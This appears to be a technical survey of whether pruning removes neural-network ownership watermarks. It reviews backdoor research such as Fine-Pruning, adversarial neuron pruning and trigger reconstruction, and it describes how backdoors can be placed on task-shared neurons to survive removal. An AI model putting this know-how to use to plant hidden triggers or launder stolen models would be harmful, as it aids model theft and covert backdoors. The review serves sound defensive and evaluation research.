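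A watermark can also miss such a high threshold before any pruning. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Zhang's noise-based scheme in *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* and measured trigger recall of 99% in a VGG-16 but only 25% in a small LeNet-5. For the logo version, recall was 100% and 69%, respectively. If a comparison reports only whether the owner detects the mark, a failure could therefore mean either that pruning destroyed the watermark or that training never properly embedded it.

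The 2018 results also favour DeepSigns, which had the one clear failure in the larger study. That failure was on MNIST, while the 2018 pruning results cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2018 researchers also came from the group that developed DeepSigns. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rank schemes by their results on one or two networks.

### Two watermarks that hold to about 60% sparsity

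Sun and colleagues labelled their trigger images with an extra class that the classifier does not otherwise need. They trained a LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and added 100 handwritten zeros labelled as an eleventh class. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they used 100 pictures of apples. Each model assigned the extra class to all 100 of its trigger images. Accuracy on ordinary images was 90.35% for the marked LeNet-5 and 89.22% for the VGG-16, both slightly higher than for the unmarked versions.

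They then removed the smallest weights in every convolutional and fully connected layer. Below 60% sparsity, trigger recall stayed above 91% in LeNet-5 and above 99% in VGG-16. At higher sparsities recall declined, but ordinary accuracy also dropped sharply, so an attacker who pruned that far would be left with a model of little use.

The extra class makes chance matches very unlikely, because an unmarked ten-class model has no eleventh output. It is also an obvious weak point. Anyone who opens the model file can count eleven outputs, run some ordinary images to find the one the model never predicts, and delete it. The model would then classify ordinary images almost exactly as before, but it would have to assign the trigger images to one of the other ten classes. Sun and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot remove the extra class, but they did not test this simple form of structured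 pruning.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key*, avoid a separate trigger set. They divide each image into small square blocks and invert some of the colour values in each block, using the same secret binary key for every block. A value *v* becomes 255 − *v* if its key bit is 1 and stays the same if the bit is 0. They train the network on both the plain and the transformed images, with their true labels.

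To check a suspect model, the owner sends it ordinary test images in both versions and counts how often the two answers agree. A model trained with the key recognises the same object in both. An unmarked model sees the transformed image as nearly meaningless and agrees only about as often as chance would predict. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Block width in pixels | Accuracy on plain images | Accuracy on transformed images | Agreement with the correct key | Agreement with a wrong key |
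|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.74% | 93.43% | 95.87% | 10.26% |
| 4 | 92.99% | 92.24% | 94.20% | 15.75% |
| 32 | 93.88% | 89.00% | 91.08% | 87.78% |
| Unmarked model | 95.45% | 11.34% | 11.43% | 12.12% |

When blocks are as wide as the whole image, a wrong key works almost as well as the right one, so the agreement no longer identifies the owner. AprilPyone and Kiya therefore tested pruning with block widths of 2 and 4. Under magnitude pruning, both accuracy and agreement held up to 60% sparsity and dropped beyond it.

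They fall together because the watermark consists of correct classifications. If a model classifies both versions of an image correctly, its two answers must agree. So if *a* is the accuracy on plain images and *b* the accuracy on transformed ones,

agreement ≥ *a* + *b* − 1.

For the model with two-pixel blocks, this gives at least 86.17%. The measured figure is higher because the model often makes the same mistake on both versions. To bring agreement down to 50% while keeping 88% accuracy on plain images, an attacker would have to cut accuracy on transformed images from 93% to 62% or less. The network learned both abilities from the same 50,000 images, and magnitude pruning has no means of destroying much of one while largely preserving the other.

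This protection lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with the unmarked model. The smallest blocks, two by two pixels with three colours, also need a key of only 12 bits, which allows just 4,096 possibilities. An attacker who suspected the method could try every key, find the one with high agreement, and then measure the watermark after each round of pruning. Blocks of four by four pixels need 48 bits, which makes such a search far harder.

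### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer watermarks mostly show the same pattern. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that pruning removed its watermark only at sparsity levels where the models could no longer do their ordinary tasks. Those levels were 90% on CIFAR-10 and 100%, where every weight is zero, on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST.

However, high trigger recall can be misleading when pruning has ruined the network. If all the trigger images share one assigned label and the damaged network gives every image that label, recall is 100% even though nothing of the watermark remains. Comparing recall with the share of ordinary images that receive the same label would reveal this. The problem matters little at moderate sparsities, where the network still classifies well, but it weakens claims that a watermark survives at sparsities of 90% or more.

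The pattern also extends beyond ordinary classification. *StealthMark* (2026) watermarks models that outline organs or lesions in medical images. It was tested with global magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights of all layers together and can therefore cut much more from one layer than from another. Pruning to 50% sparsity weakened the watermark response only slightly. *ArmSSL* (2026) watermarks an encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of features. The attacker adapts the encoder to a new task and then prunes it. Verification barely changed below 40% sparsity. At 99% sparsity, accuracy on the new tasks fell to between about 10% and 25%.

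These encoders were trained with a newer method, but their architecture, ResNet, dates from 2015. Large pretrained image models have had milder tests. *ActiveMark* (2025) and *RandMark* (2026) are both designed for visual foundation models, which are pretrained for many tasks. Both apply magnitude pruning at only two levels, 20% and 40%. If the weights follow a normal curve, the smallest 20% account for about 0.4% of the sum of squared weights, and the smallest 40% for about 3.5%. Both papers call 40% "aggressive", but surviving it would be little evidence that a watermark can survive the 60% or 80% that attackers have tried on older networks.

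Ngo and colleagues tested trigger-based watermarks in a vision transformer as well as a ResNet, but they studied fine-tuning, not pruning. They found that retraining a fine-tuned model on its original training data, without any trigger images, could restore up to 100% of the trigger recall if the weights had not moved too far. A watermark may therefore still be partly present even when recall is low after an attack. An owner could use this method only with permission to retrain the suspect copy.

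## Does pruning work better when aimed at particular neurons?

Targeted pruning can remove a trigger response that untargeted pruning leaves intact, but only if the network responds to the secret inputs through neurons that its ordinary task hardly uses, and the attacker can find those neurons without having the secret inputs. Many simple backdoors meet both conditions, and targeted pruning removes them with little loss of accuracy. But an owner can train a watermark to rely on the same neurons as the task, so that pruning them damages both.

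Most of the evidence comes from research on malicious backdoors, where an attacker plants the secret response and a defender tries to prune it away without knowing the trigger. A thief with a watermarked model is in the defender's position. These papers report an attack success rate, usually the share of trigger inputs that get the planted answer, which corresponds to trigger recall.

### Dormant neurons

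Observations of a traffic-sign network first suggested that backdoors occupy neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same pattern in networks for faces and speech. They call a neuron dormant when its output is zero. Deleting a neuron that is dormant on every ordinary input cannot change the network's answers to those inputs. Magnitude pruning can change them, because even a small weight may affect the output.

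Liu and colleagues delete neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average output on ordinary inputs, and stop when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. Suppose a layer has four neurons with these average outputs:

| Neuron | On ordinary inputs | On trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.01 | 3.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| D | 2.20 | 1.90 |

The person pruning sees only the column for ordinary inputs, and so deletes A first, then B, then C. Removing A changes nothing. Removing B eliminates the response to the trigger and barely lowers accuracy. Removing C starts to harm ordinary answers, which is the signal to stop. Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in real networks. A thief can use their stopping rule too, because it requires measuring accuracy but not trigger recall, which the thief can't measure.

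They pruned the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks until accuracy had dropped by more than 4%:

| Network | Trigger | Planted answer | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | A pair of sunglasses | One chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | The next digit | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note | Any wrong type of sign | 98% | 35% |

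In each network, attack success collapsed somewhere between 68% and 82% sparsity in that layer, while accuracy was still close to its original level.

Part of the 35% for traffic signs comes from counting any wrong answer on a sign with a sticky note as a success for this backdoor, even if the backdoor did not cause it. The 13% for speech is about what guessing among ten digits would give. But an unmarked network that could still recognize the digit despite the noise would give the planted answer much less often, so an owner who compared the two networks might still be able to argue that the marked one is theirs.

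### A backdoor on busy neurons

Liu and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive this pruning. They train a network on clean data and delete its dormant neurons. Next they train the smaller network on data that includes trigger inputs, so the remaining neurons have to learn both the original task and the backdoor. If there are too few neurons for that, they put one back and train again. Finally they restore the deleted neurons, lowering their biases (the constants added to their weighted sums) so that they stay inactive. Pruning the finished network by average output removes these inactive neurons first, and then neurons that both the task and the backdoor need.

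The counter-attack worked on all three networks. For faces, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor weakened. For speech, pruning until attack success fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% without the counter-attack. For traffic signs, accuracy fell while attack success stayed high. A model owner also controls training and could follow the same steps to protect a watermark.

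In response, they added fine-tuning on ordinary data after the pruning. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so it should miss a backdoor on dormant neurons and alter one on busy neurons. Pruning should handle the dormant case. The table shows the attack success they measured for the original backdoors and for the versions moved onto busy neurons:

| Network and backdoor | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
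|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, busy neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, busy neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, busy neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combined treatment lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it for traffic signs.

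The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well, because adding pruning to fine-tuning helps a great deal against the original backdoor but little against the one on busy neurons. Two other results do not fit. Fine-tuning alone removed the original face backdoor, which it should have missed. It also left the busy-neuron speech backdoor at 52%, while fine-tuning and pruning together removed it completely, even though pruning should have removed only decoys. Pruning may also have removed some of the shared neurons.

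### Sensitive neurons and strong amplifiers

A neuron's average output is a crude guide to its role in a backdoor, because a neuron can be mildly active on ordinary inputs and still matter most to the backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for neurons where a small change causes the network to make errors. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ each lie between −ε and ε.

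Suppose the weighted inputs of a neuron add up to 2.0 on an ordinary image and its bias is −2.1. The total is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. If ε is 0.2, the weighted inputs can add up to as much as 2.4 and the bias can shrink to −1.68, so the neuron can output 0.72. If the neuron carries a backdoor, this output pushes the network towards the planted answer even without the trigger. A decoy with a bias of −5 would still output zero.

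Wu and Wang chose the changes to all neurons together to cause the most errors on ordinary images. With the same limit on the size of the changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of the wrong answers were the backdoor's target class.

To decide which neurons to delete, they give each one a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and minimise

α L(*m*) + (1 − α) max L(*m* + δ, ξ).

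L(*m*) is the loss on ordinary images when the masks scale the neurons' weights, and the second term is the loss under the worst changes within the limit. The masks therefore keep neurons that accuracy depends on and suppress those that make the network fragile. The method then removes neurons whose masks are below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, which helps explain why a small sample of images is enough to fit the masks.

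With 500 CIFAR-10 images and six kinds of backdoor, the averages were:

| Method | Attack success | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 |

Fine-Pruning did worst against a backdoor that blends its pattern into the image. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time after Fine-Pruning, compared with less than 1% after adversarial neuron pruning. On average, strong fine-tuning reduced attack success almost as much as adversarial neuron pruning did, so the main benefit of choosing the neurons well was that the model kept more of its accuracy.

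This result comes from six malicious backdoors and may not carry over to every watermark. Each backdoor follows a general rule that links a kind of change in the image to a class. Adi's randomly labelled images follow no such rule, so the network may store their labels less compactly.

Very high outputs may also help identify which neurons to prune. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found that a trigger raised the peak output in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier, and they removed neurons with unusually high peaks. Attack success fell from 81.61% to 48.42%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Stricter pruning reduced attack success only to 42.99% and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The classifier had 43 classes, so an owner could still easily recognise a watermark with 43% recall.

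The experiment also suggests that a thief who can't measure the watermark directly could roughly estimate the real trigger's success rate with an imitation trigger built from the network itself. The pruning that lowered the real trigger's rate to 48.42% lowered the imitation's from 74.36% to 40.87%.

A thief who has no images can still use the weights to choose which channels to prune. The thief can calculate the most that each channel could amplify a small change in its input, then delete channels whose value is far above the others in the same layer, on the assumption that a small trigger needs strong amplification to override the rest of the image. This may also delete useful channels that amplify strongly, and it may miss a watermark made of whole images, like Adi's, which has no other content to override.

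### Rebuilding the trigger

An imitation trigger can also show the thief where to prune. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, tested this on watermarks. They start with Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, which searches for the smallest change that sends any image to a given class. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

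*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

For each class, the search minimises the network's loss for that class on the altered images, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. If a watermark has made it easy to push images into one class, the pattern found for that class may share features with the owner's trigger.

Next they run images with and without the imitation trigger through the network and compare each neuron's average output. If the trigger raises a neuron's average output by more than a threshold, they set that neuron's incoming weights to zero. Finally they retrain the network on ordinary images and on images with the imitation trigger, this time with correct labels.

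They tried this on Adi's scheme, both with the mark trained in from the start and with the mark added to a finished network, and on Zhang's three schemes. In their versions of Zhang's schemes, all trigger images share one label. The table shows the results after one round:

| Watermark | Trigger recall | Highest recall of an unmarked network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added content, MNIST | 100% → 0.01% | 1.5% | 99.90% → 98.34% |
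| Noise, MNIST | 99.99% → 0.07% | 6% | 99.86% → 97.45% |
| Unrelated images, MNIST | 99.71% → 15% | 20% | 99.92% → 98.33% |
| Added content, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 1.4% | 5% | 90.24% → 87.65% |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.50% | 4% | 89.01% → 84.14% |
| Unrelated images, CIFAR-10 | 99.94% → 16% | 52% | 89.77% → 85.34% |
| Adi, added later, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 7% | 12% | 91.55% → 88.25% |
| Adi, from the start, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 7% | 12% | 91.85% → 84.73% |

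Recall ended below that of an unmarked network in all eight cases, and in seven of them accuracy fell by no more than five points. For the CIFAR-10 watermark with added content, Zhang and colleagues had reported 99.47% recall after 90% pruning, which lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. Laundering left far less recall, 1.4%, and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, though on a different network.

Pruning alone does not explain the attack's success, because the last step trains the network to ignore the imitation trigger. Aiken and colleagues argue that all three steps are needed, but their main results do not separate the effect of zeroing neurons from that of retraining.

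Adi's watermarks were the hardest to attack. For Zhang's schemes, Aiken and colleagues used a set of images equal in number to 0.6% of the original training set, a few dozen per class. For Adi's they used 10.8%, or about 5,400 images, and they didn't zero neurons in the first half of the network because doing so badly hurt accuracy. Adi's trigger images have random labels, so there is no single class for the search to find, and much of the attack's effect may have come from retraining on far more data.

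In one case, the standard for removal was also easy for a thief to meet. The unrelated images were handwritten 1s labelled "airplane", and an unmarked CIFAR-10 network gave up to 52% of them that label. These images look alike, so a network that classifies one as an airplane will probably classify many others the same way. A watermark like this is poor evidence of ownership even before any attack.

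### Watermarks that share neurons with the task

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, first checked whether an ordinary watermark uses different neurons from the classifier's main task. They trained a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, using a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Images with the square activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and mostly different ones. This supports the dormant-neuron hypothesis for at least one simple watermark.

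Their own scheme, entangled watermarking, is meant to prevent this separation. If the owner wants ones with a white square to count as nines, the activations for those ones should mix with the activations for real nines. To measure the mixing, they take each image *i* and calculate

−log [ Σ exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/*T*) over the other images *j* in its own group ÷ Σ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/*T*) over all other images *k* ],

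and average over all images. Here *d* is the distance between two images' activations, the two groups are the trigger images and the ordinary images of the assigned class, and *T* sets how much nearby images count. If the groups lie far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the result is close to 0. If two equally large groups overlap completely, the fraction is about a half and the result about 0.69. Training rewards high values in several layers while it also teaches the network the right answers.

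The neurons that respond to the trigger are also active on ordinary images, so pruning by average output does not single them out. Jia and colleagues tested this on two datasets. To bring the watermark's success rate below 20%, they had to prune so much that accuracy dropped by more than 40 points. Adding fine-tuning helped the attacker, but the watermark still succeeded about 20% of the time even with around half of the neurons gone. They calculate that this rate is enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries.

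In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 had very low recall after untargeted pruning, but it had barely worked before pruning. Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 watermark was also weak before any attack, at 25.74% compared with 99.9% on MNIST, both measured as the excess over an unmarked network. They found entangling difficult in residual networks, the type they used for CIFAR-10.

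Another difference is that the later study pruned the watermarked network itself, as a thief with the weights would, while Jia and colleagues pruned a copy trained from scratch on that network's answers. The copy picked up any trigger response by learning the ordinary task, so it had probably already lost whatever part of the response was easy to separate from that task. They also fine-tuned the copy on labels from the watermarked network, which they note carry information about the watermark. A thief using correctly labelled images from elsewhere would not reinforce the watermark this way. Their results therefore support the idea of shared neurons, but may overstate how well the original network's watermark would resist pruning.

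### Triggers that change from image to image

A malicious backdoor can resist pruning without any special term in its training. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise, so every image carried a different trigger. They compared this backdoor with two that use a fixed square in the corner, one solid and one nearly transparent, by pruning the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 as in Fine-Pruning. With 20% of the neurons removed, attack success had dropped sharply for both fixed triggers, to below 10% for the nearly transparent one, but was still above 95% for the changing trigger on images of both objects and faces.

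Li and colleagues suggest that a few independent neurons can detect a fixed pattern because it is simple, while a changing one needs more of the network. Another of their experiments makes this less certain. When they added the noise made for one image to a different image, it worked 98.1% of the time on faces, compared with 23.3% on objects. The face network had evidently learned something common to all the triggers, yet its backdoor resisted pruning just as well. The difference may come from where the triggers are, since the noise covers the whole image and the squares fill only a corner. Pruning 20% is also mild compared with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where backdoors collapsed only above 68%.

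A more recent test covers spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and send a pulse when they reach a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in networks that process recordings from motion-sensitive cameras. The trigger alters only the timing of the recorded events. The backdoor is "clean-label", meaning that the researchers altered only training examples from the target class and left every label correct.

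Riaño and colleagues ranked the neurons in one late layer by average firing rate on ordinary recordings and removed the least active first, stopping once accuracy had fallen by four points. In three of six network and dataset combinations, attack success did not change. The largest declines were 25 and 28 points, but they varied so much between three training runs that they may be due to chance. They explain that the neurons that learn a clean-label backdoor have to be ones the target class already uses, so the backdoor creates no dormant neurons to remove.

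This is plausible, but they did not prune a backdoor with false labels in the same networks for comparison, so the resistance could also come from the timing trigger or from the spiking networks themselves. They did not test fine-tuning either, but expect it to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since fine-tuning weakened all three of their backdoors on busy neurons.

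### Secrecy and the cost of sharing

A trigger is also harder to rebuild when the watermark shares neurons with the task. Neural Cleanse flags a network when its anomaly index, a measure of how unusually easy one class is to reach, exceeds 2. On Fashion-MNIST, Jia and colleagues measured an average index of 8.84 for an ordinary watermark and 1.24 for an entangled one, and the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered did not resemble the real trigger. Laundering does not depend on the index to choose a class, but it would have to start from the recovered pattern, and a misleading pattern would lead it to the wrong neurons.

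An attacker who knows how the owner made the watermark may be able to separate it from the task. Jia and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything about the scheme except the trigger images' original class and the class they were assigned to. The attacker guesses both classes and trains a copy of the model to separate their activations. On Fashion-MNIST, a correct guess cut the watermark's success from 48.81% to 6.34%, while a wrong one left it at 22.82%. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs, so an attacker might have to train up to 90 copies to find the right one.

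Across the networks that Jia and colleagues tested, entangling lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average compared with an ordinary watermark, and by about three points in the worst case. It also required more computation, because training took one and a half to two times as much data. The scheme became less effective as the number of classes grew, so it is least dependable on the larger tasks where a stolen model is likely to be worth most.

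## How much sparsity does removal need, and what does it cost?

To remove a watermark by pruning, an attacker must prune enough to make the owner's test fail without making the network useless. The verification point is the lowest sparsity at which the watermark's score falls below the decision threshold, and the accuracy point is the lowest sparsity at which the loss of ordinary accuracy exceeds the accuracy budget. Removal succeeds only if the verification point is at a lower sparsity than the accuracy point, which is not the case in most published experiments.

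An attacker can measure the sparsity at which accuracy falls too far, but not the sparsity at which the watermark disappears. If further pruning never strengthens the watermark, the best plan is to prune until accuracy is almost as low as the attacker will accept, because a watermark that survives this would also have survived milder pruning.

### Finding the two points

Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, put a 256-bit message into one layer of a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and set randomly chosen weights in that layer to zero. They tried both Uchida's method and their own, which fits longer messages into a layer:

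| Sparsity in the marked layer | Test error, Uchida's method | Wrong bits | Test error, newer method | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.45% | 0% | 8.20% | 0% |
| 30% | 8.99% | 0% | 8.87% | 0% |
| 50% | 10.86% | 0% | 12.37% | 0% |
| 60% | 15.35% | 0% | 19.23% | 0% |
| 70% | 21.15% | 0% | 25.95% | 6.64% |

With a budget of five percentage points, the accuracy point lies between 50% and 60% sparsity for both networks. With a budget of half a point, it would lie between 20% and 30%. The verification point lies above 70%, because even with 17 of the 256 bits wrong, about 93% are correct, and an owner needs only about 55%.

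Many papers report a single sparsity instead of a curve. If neither accuracy nor the watermark recovers with further pruning, one measurement has four possible outcomes:

| | Accuracy loss within budget | Accuracy loss over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark verified | Undecided, both points lie higher | Removal fails |
| Watermark not verified | Removal succeeds | Undecided, both points have passed |

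*Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) contains several of these outcomes. It compares watermarked ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 after the removal of 80% of their weights. The schemes include Adi's abstract images and *RIGA*, along with DeepIPR, which stores bits in passport layers, DAWN, which changes the labels of some ordinary images, and CosWM, which adds a faint wave-shaped signal to the output probabilities. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy and then watermark accuracy, in percent:

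| Scheme | Before | 80% pruned | Pruned, then retrained | Fine-tuned only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 90.67 / 100 | 88.59 / 75.61 | 88.38 / 38.00 | 92.43 / 52.31 |
| DeepIPR | 92.11 / 100 | 88.27 / 94.87 | 94.34 / 69.53 | 92.55 / 70.48 |
| *RIGA* | 94.43 / 100 | 77.98 / 100 | 93.40 / 100 | 93.34 / 99.24 |
| DAWN | 79.27 / 88.80 | 11.50 / 12.80 | 78.48 / 0 | 80.34 / 0 |
| CosWM | 95.14 / 88.28 | 52.45 / 57.39 | 94.59 / 75.85 | 95.00 / 82.97 |

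Pruning alone clearly fails against *RIGA*, since the network lost 16 points of accuracy and the whole message stayed readable. For Adi's scheme and DeepIPR, both the network and the watermark survived, so only a test at higher sparsity could show which fails first. DAWN's network and watermark both fell to about the level of guessing, so its test needed a lower sparsity.

*Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (2025), which watermarks networks that have trainable activation functions, tests pruning at 60% because that rate already considerably harms the model. It reports that pruning removed the watermarks of many competing methods. This leaves open whether pruning is a useful attack on those methods, since a thief would gain only if the watermarks had already failed at a lower sparsity, where the model still worked.

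*ComMark* (2025) reports watermark success above 95% after 90% pruning on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 50% for other methods. Because this comparison uses a single sparsity, it doesn't show how much pruning would remove each watermark or how much would make the model unusable. A success rate just under 50% may also still be enough to prove ownership.

*Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) introduces GradSigns, a watermark that stores bits in how the network's loss changes when certain pixels change slightly, and compares it with other watermarks. The test prunes each watermarked network at ten rates from 0% to 90%, fine-tunes every result, and records the lowest watermark accuracy among the networks that stay within 10% of the original accuracy. Only GradSigns remained verifiable on all three datasets. But the ten rates include 0%, so fine-tuning alone may have caused some of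 the other watermarks to fail.

### Network size and the units removed

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured the accuracy point directly. Their "prune potential" is the highest sparsity at which a network loses no more than half a percentage point of accuracy. They alternated pruning with retraining, and tested the networks both on ordinary images and on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The table gives the results for removing the smallest single weights and the filters with the smallest total weight:

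| Network and dataset | Weights, ordinary images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, ordinary images | Filters, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

An attacker can remove a far larger share of the single weights in a large network trained on an easy task than of the filters in an ImageNet classifier without damaging the model. An attacker who tests only on clean images may overestimate how much pruning the model can take. These figures overstate what a thief could prune without the original data and training schedule, because Liebenwein and colleagues used both to retrain after every round.

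The choice of layers also matters. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) compares pruning a whole network with pruning only its fully connected layers. Its watermark uses 40, 64 or 128 ordinary training images as triggers. A cryptographic hash of all the trigger images, combined with a secret key, determines their labels, so a thief cannot easily invent a matching trigger set later. Before pruning, trigger recall was between 82.5% and 92.5%.

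They removed weights at random, at rates up to 99%, and averaged 50 pruning rounds for each point on the curve. They accepted an ownership claim if a random key had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of matching as well. With ten classes, this required a recall of 38% for 40 triggers, 32% for 64 and 25% for 128.

Pruning only the fully connected layers enough to bring recall down to these levels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least half, whether the network was trained from scratch or adapted from ImageNet. On handwritten digits and clothing images, accuracy fell to about 80% or less, which is poor for such easy tasks. Pruning the whole network damaged the watermark more for a given loss of accuracy, especially on digits and clothing, but accuracy was still below 80% by the time recall with 128 triggers fell to 25%.

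Kallas and Furon attribute the difference to the number of units removed, since the same pruning rate removes more units from a whole network than from a few layers. This fits their CIFAR-10 network, whose fully connected layers hold only about 12% of the weights, but not the digit network, where those layers hold at least 70%, assuming the usual two-by-two pooling. A more likely explanation there is that damage to the early convolutional layers distorts the input to every later layer.

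Using more triggers hardly changed the relation between accuracy and recall, but it lowered the recall the owner needed. An owner can therefore raise the verification point without making the network more resistant. Using 128 triggers lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.24 points on digits and 0.9 points in the network adapted from ImageNet.

The experiment is weaker evidence about an attacker who prunes more carefully. Magnitude pruning usually preserves accuracy better than random pruning, so both points could change with magnitude pruning. Averaging over 50 rounds also hides how much the rounds differ, which matters because an attacker could prune a network 50 times and keep the most accurate copy.

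In Li, Tondi and Barni's network, randomly removing 10% of the weights in an earlier layer raised the test error by 2 points, while removing 20% in a later, larger layer raised it by less than half a point. A sparsity figure for the marked layer is therefore not directly comparable with one for another layer or for a whole network.

*REFIT* (2019) shows that the accuracy lost to pruning can depend heavily on the architecture. Like Fine-Pruning, it removes the least active neurons from the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, with only about eight of 512 neurons left, ResNet-18 lost 3 points of accuracy and VGG-16 lost 29. *REFIT* attributes ResNet-18's smaller loss to its skip connections, which carry information around the pruned layer. But on CIFAR-100, with 86% of the neurons removed, ResNet-18 lost 21 points and VGG-16 only 9, so skip connections do not always make a network easier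 to prune. Watermark recall stayed at 65% or higher in all four networks.

### Fine-tuning after pruning

Fine-tuning repairs a pruned network, so it can be pruned further before it loses accuracy, and it may also weaken the watermark. In the comparison at 80% sparsity, fine-tuning raised the DAWN model's accuracy from 11.50% to 78.48% and left none of its watermark. But fine-tuning without pruning also left none of the watermark, so pruning was unnecessary for removing it.

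The results for DeepIPR are similar, with watermark accuracy of 69.53% after pruning and retraining and 70.48% after fine-tuning alone. Pruning did help the attack on Adi's scheme, where it reduced recall from 52.31% to 38.00% but also lowered accuracy by four points. A recall of 38% is still well above the 15% threshold for 100 trigger images. CosWM's watermark became stronger again during retraining, which suggests that pruning had weakened it without erasing it.

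All these networks were retrained for 100 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training set, which is far more data than most thieves are likely to have. When *REFIT* gave the attacker only 20% of the labelled training data, ResNet-18 reached 91.10% accuracy with pruning before fine-tuning and 90.82% without it. Fine-tuning alone could remove the watermark with a suitable learning rate.

Fine-tuning can also keep the accuracy loss within a five-point budget even at the highest sparsity tested. In *NSmark* (2024), a language model pruned to 90% and then fine-tuned lost 1.2 points on a sentiment task. Its watermark extraction rate was 100% up to 80% sparsity and fell to 67% at 90%, still far above the 0% of an unmarked model.

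### Do better pruning methods help the attacker?

A pruning method that preserves accuracy better moves the accuracy point to a higher sparsity. This helps the attacker only if the verification point moves less. There is good reason to expect this for a white-box mark like Uchida's. For a given number of weights in a layer, magnitude pruning removes the smallest possible sum of squares, so any other choice does at least as much typical damage to each bit.

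In practice, pruning methods often remove similar weights. In one layer of each of two language models, *All-in-One* (2026) found that the weights removed by Wanda and SparseGPT overlapped by more than 90% with those removed by magnitude pruning. But small differences in which weights are removed, together with adjustments to the remaining weights, can greatly affect a model's abilities. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pruned the language model LLaMA-2-7B to 70% sparsity and measured its perplexity, where lower values mean better text prediction. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 5.47 to about 50,000, SparseGPT raised it to 27.77, and the paper's own gradual method, which trains a few weights between rounds of pruning, raised it to 10.99.

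A good pruning method would therefore probably damage a mark that depends only on the sizes of many weights about as much as a crude method would at the same sparsity, but it would leave the thief with a much better model. The damage would still not erase a mark with large margins, because small weights contribute little to it.

The effect of pruning on a trigger response is harder to predict because the response is one of the network's behaviours. Wanda scores connections using ordinary inputs, so it is likely to remove connections that only trigger inputs activate but preserve a watermark that shares neurons with the ordinary task.

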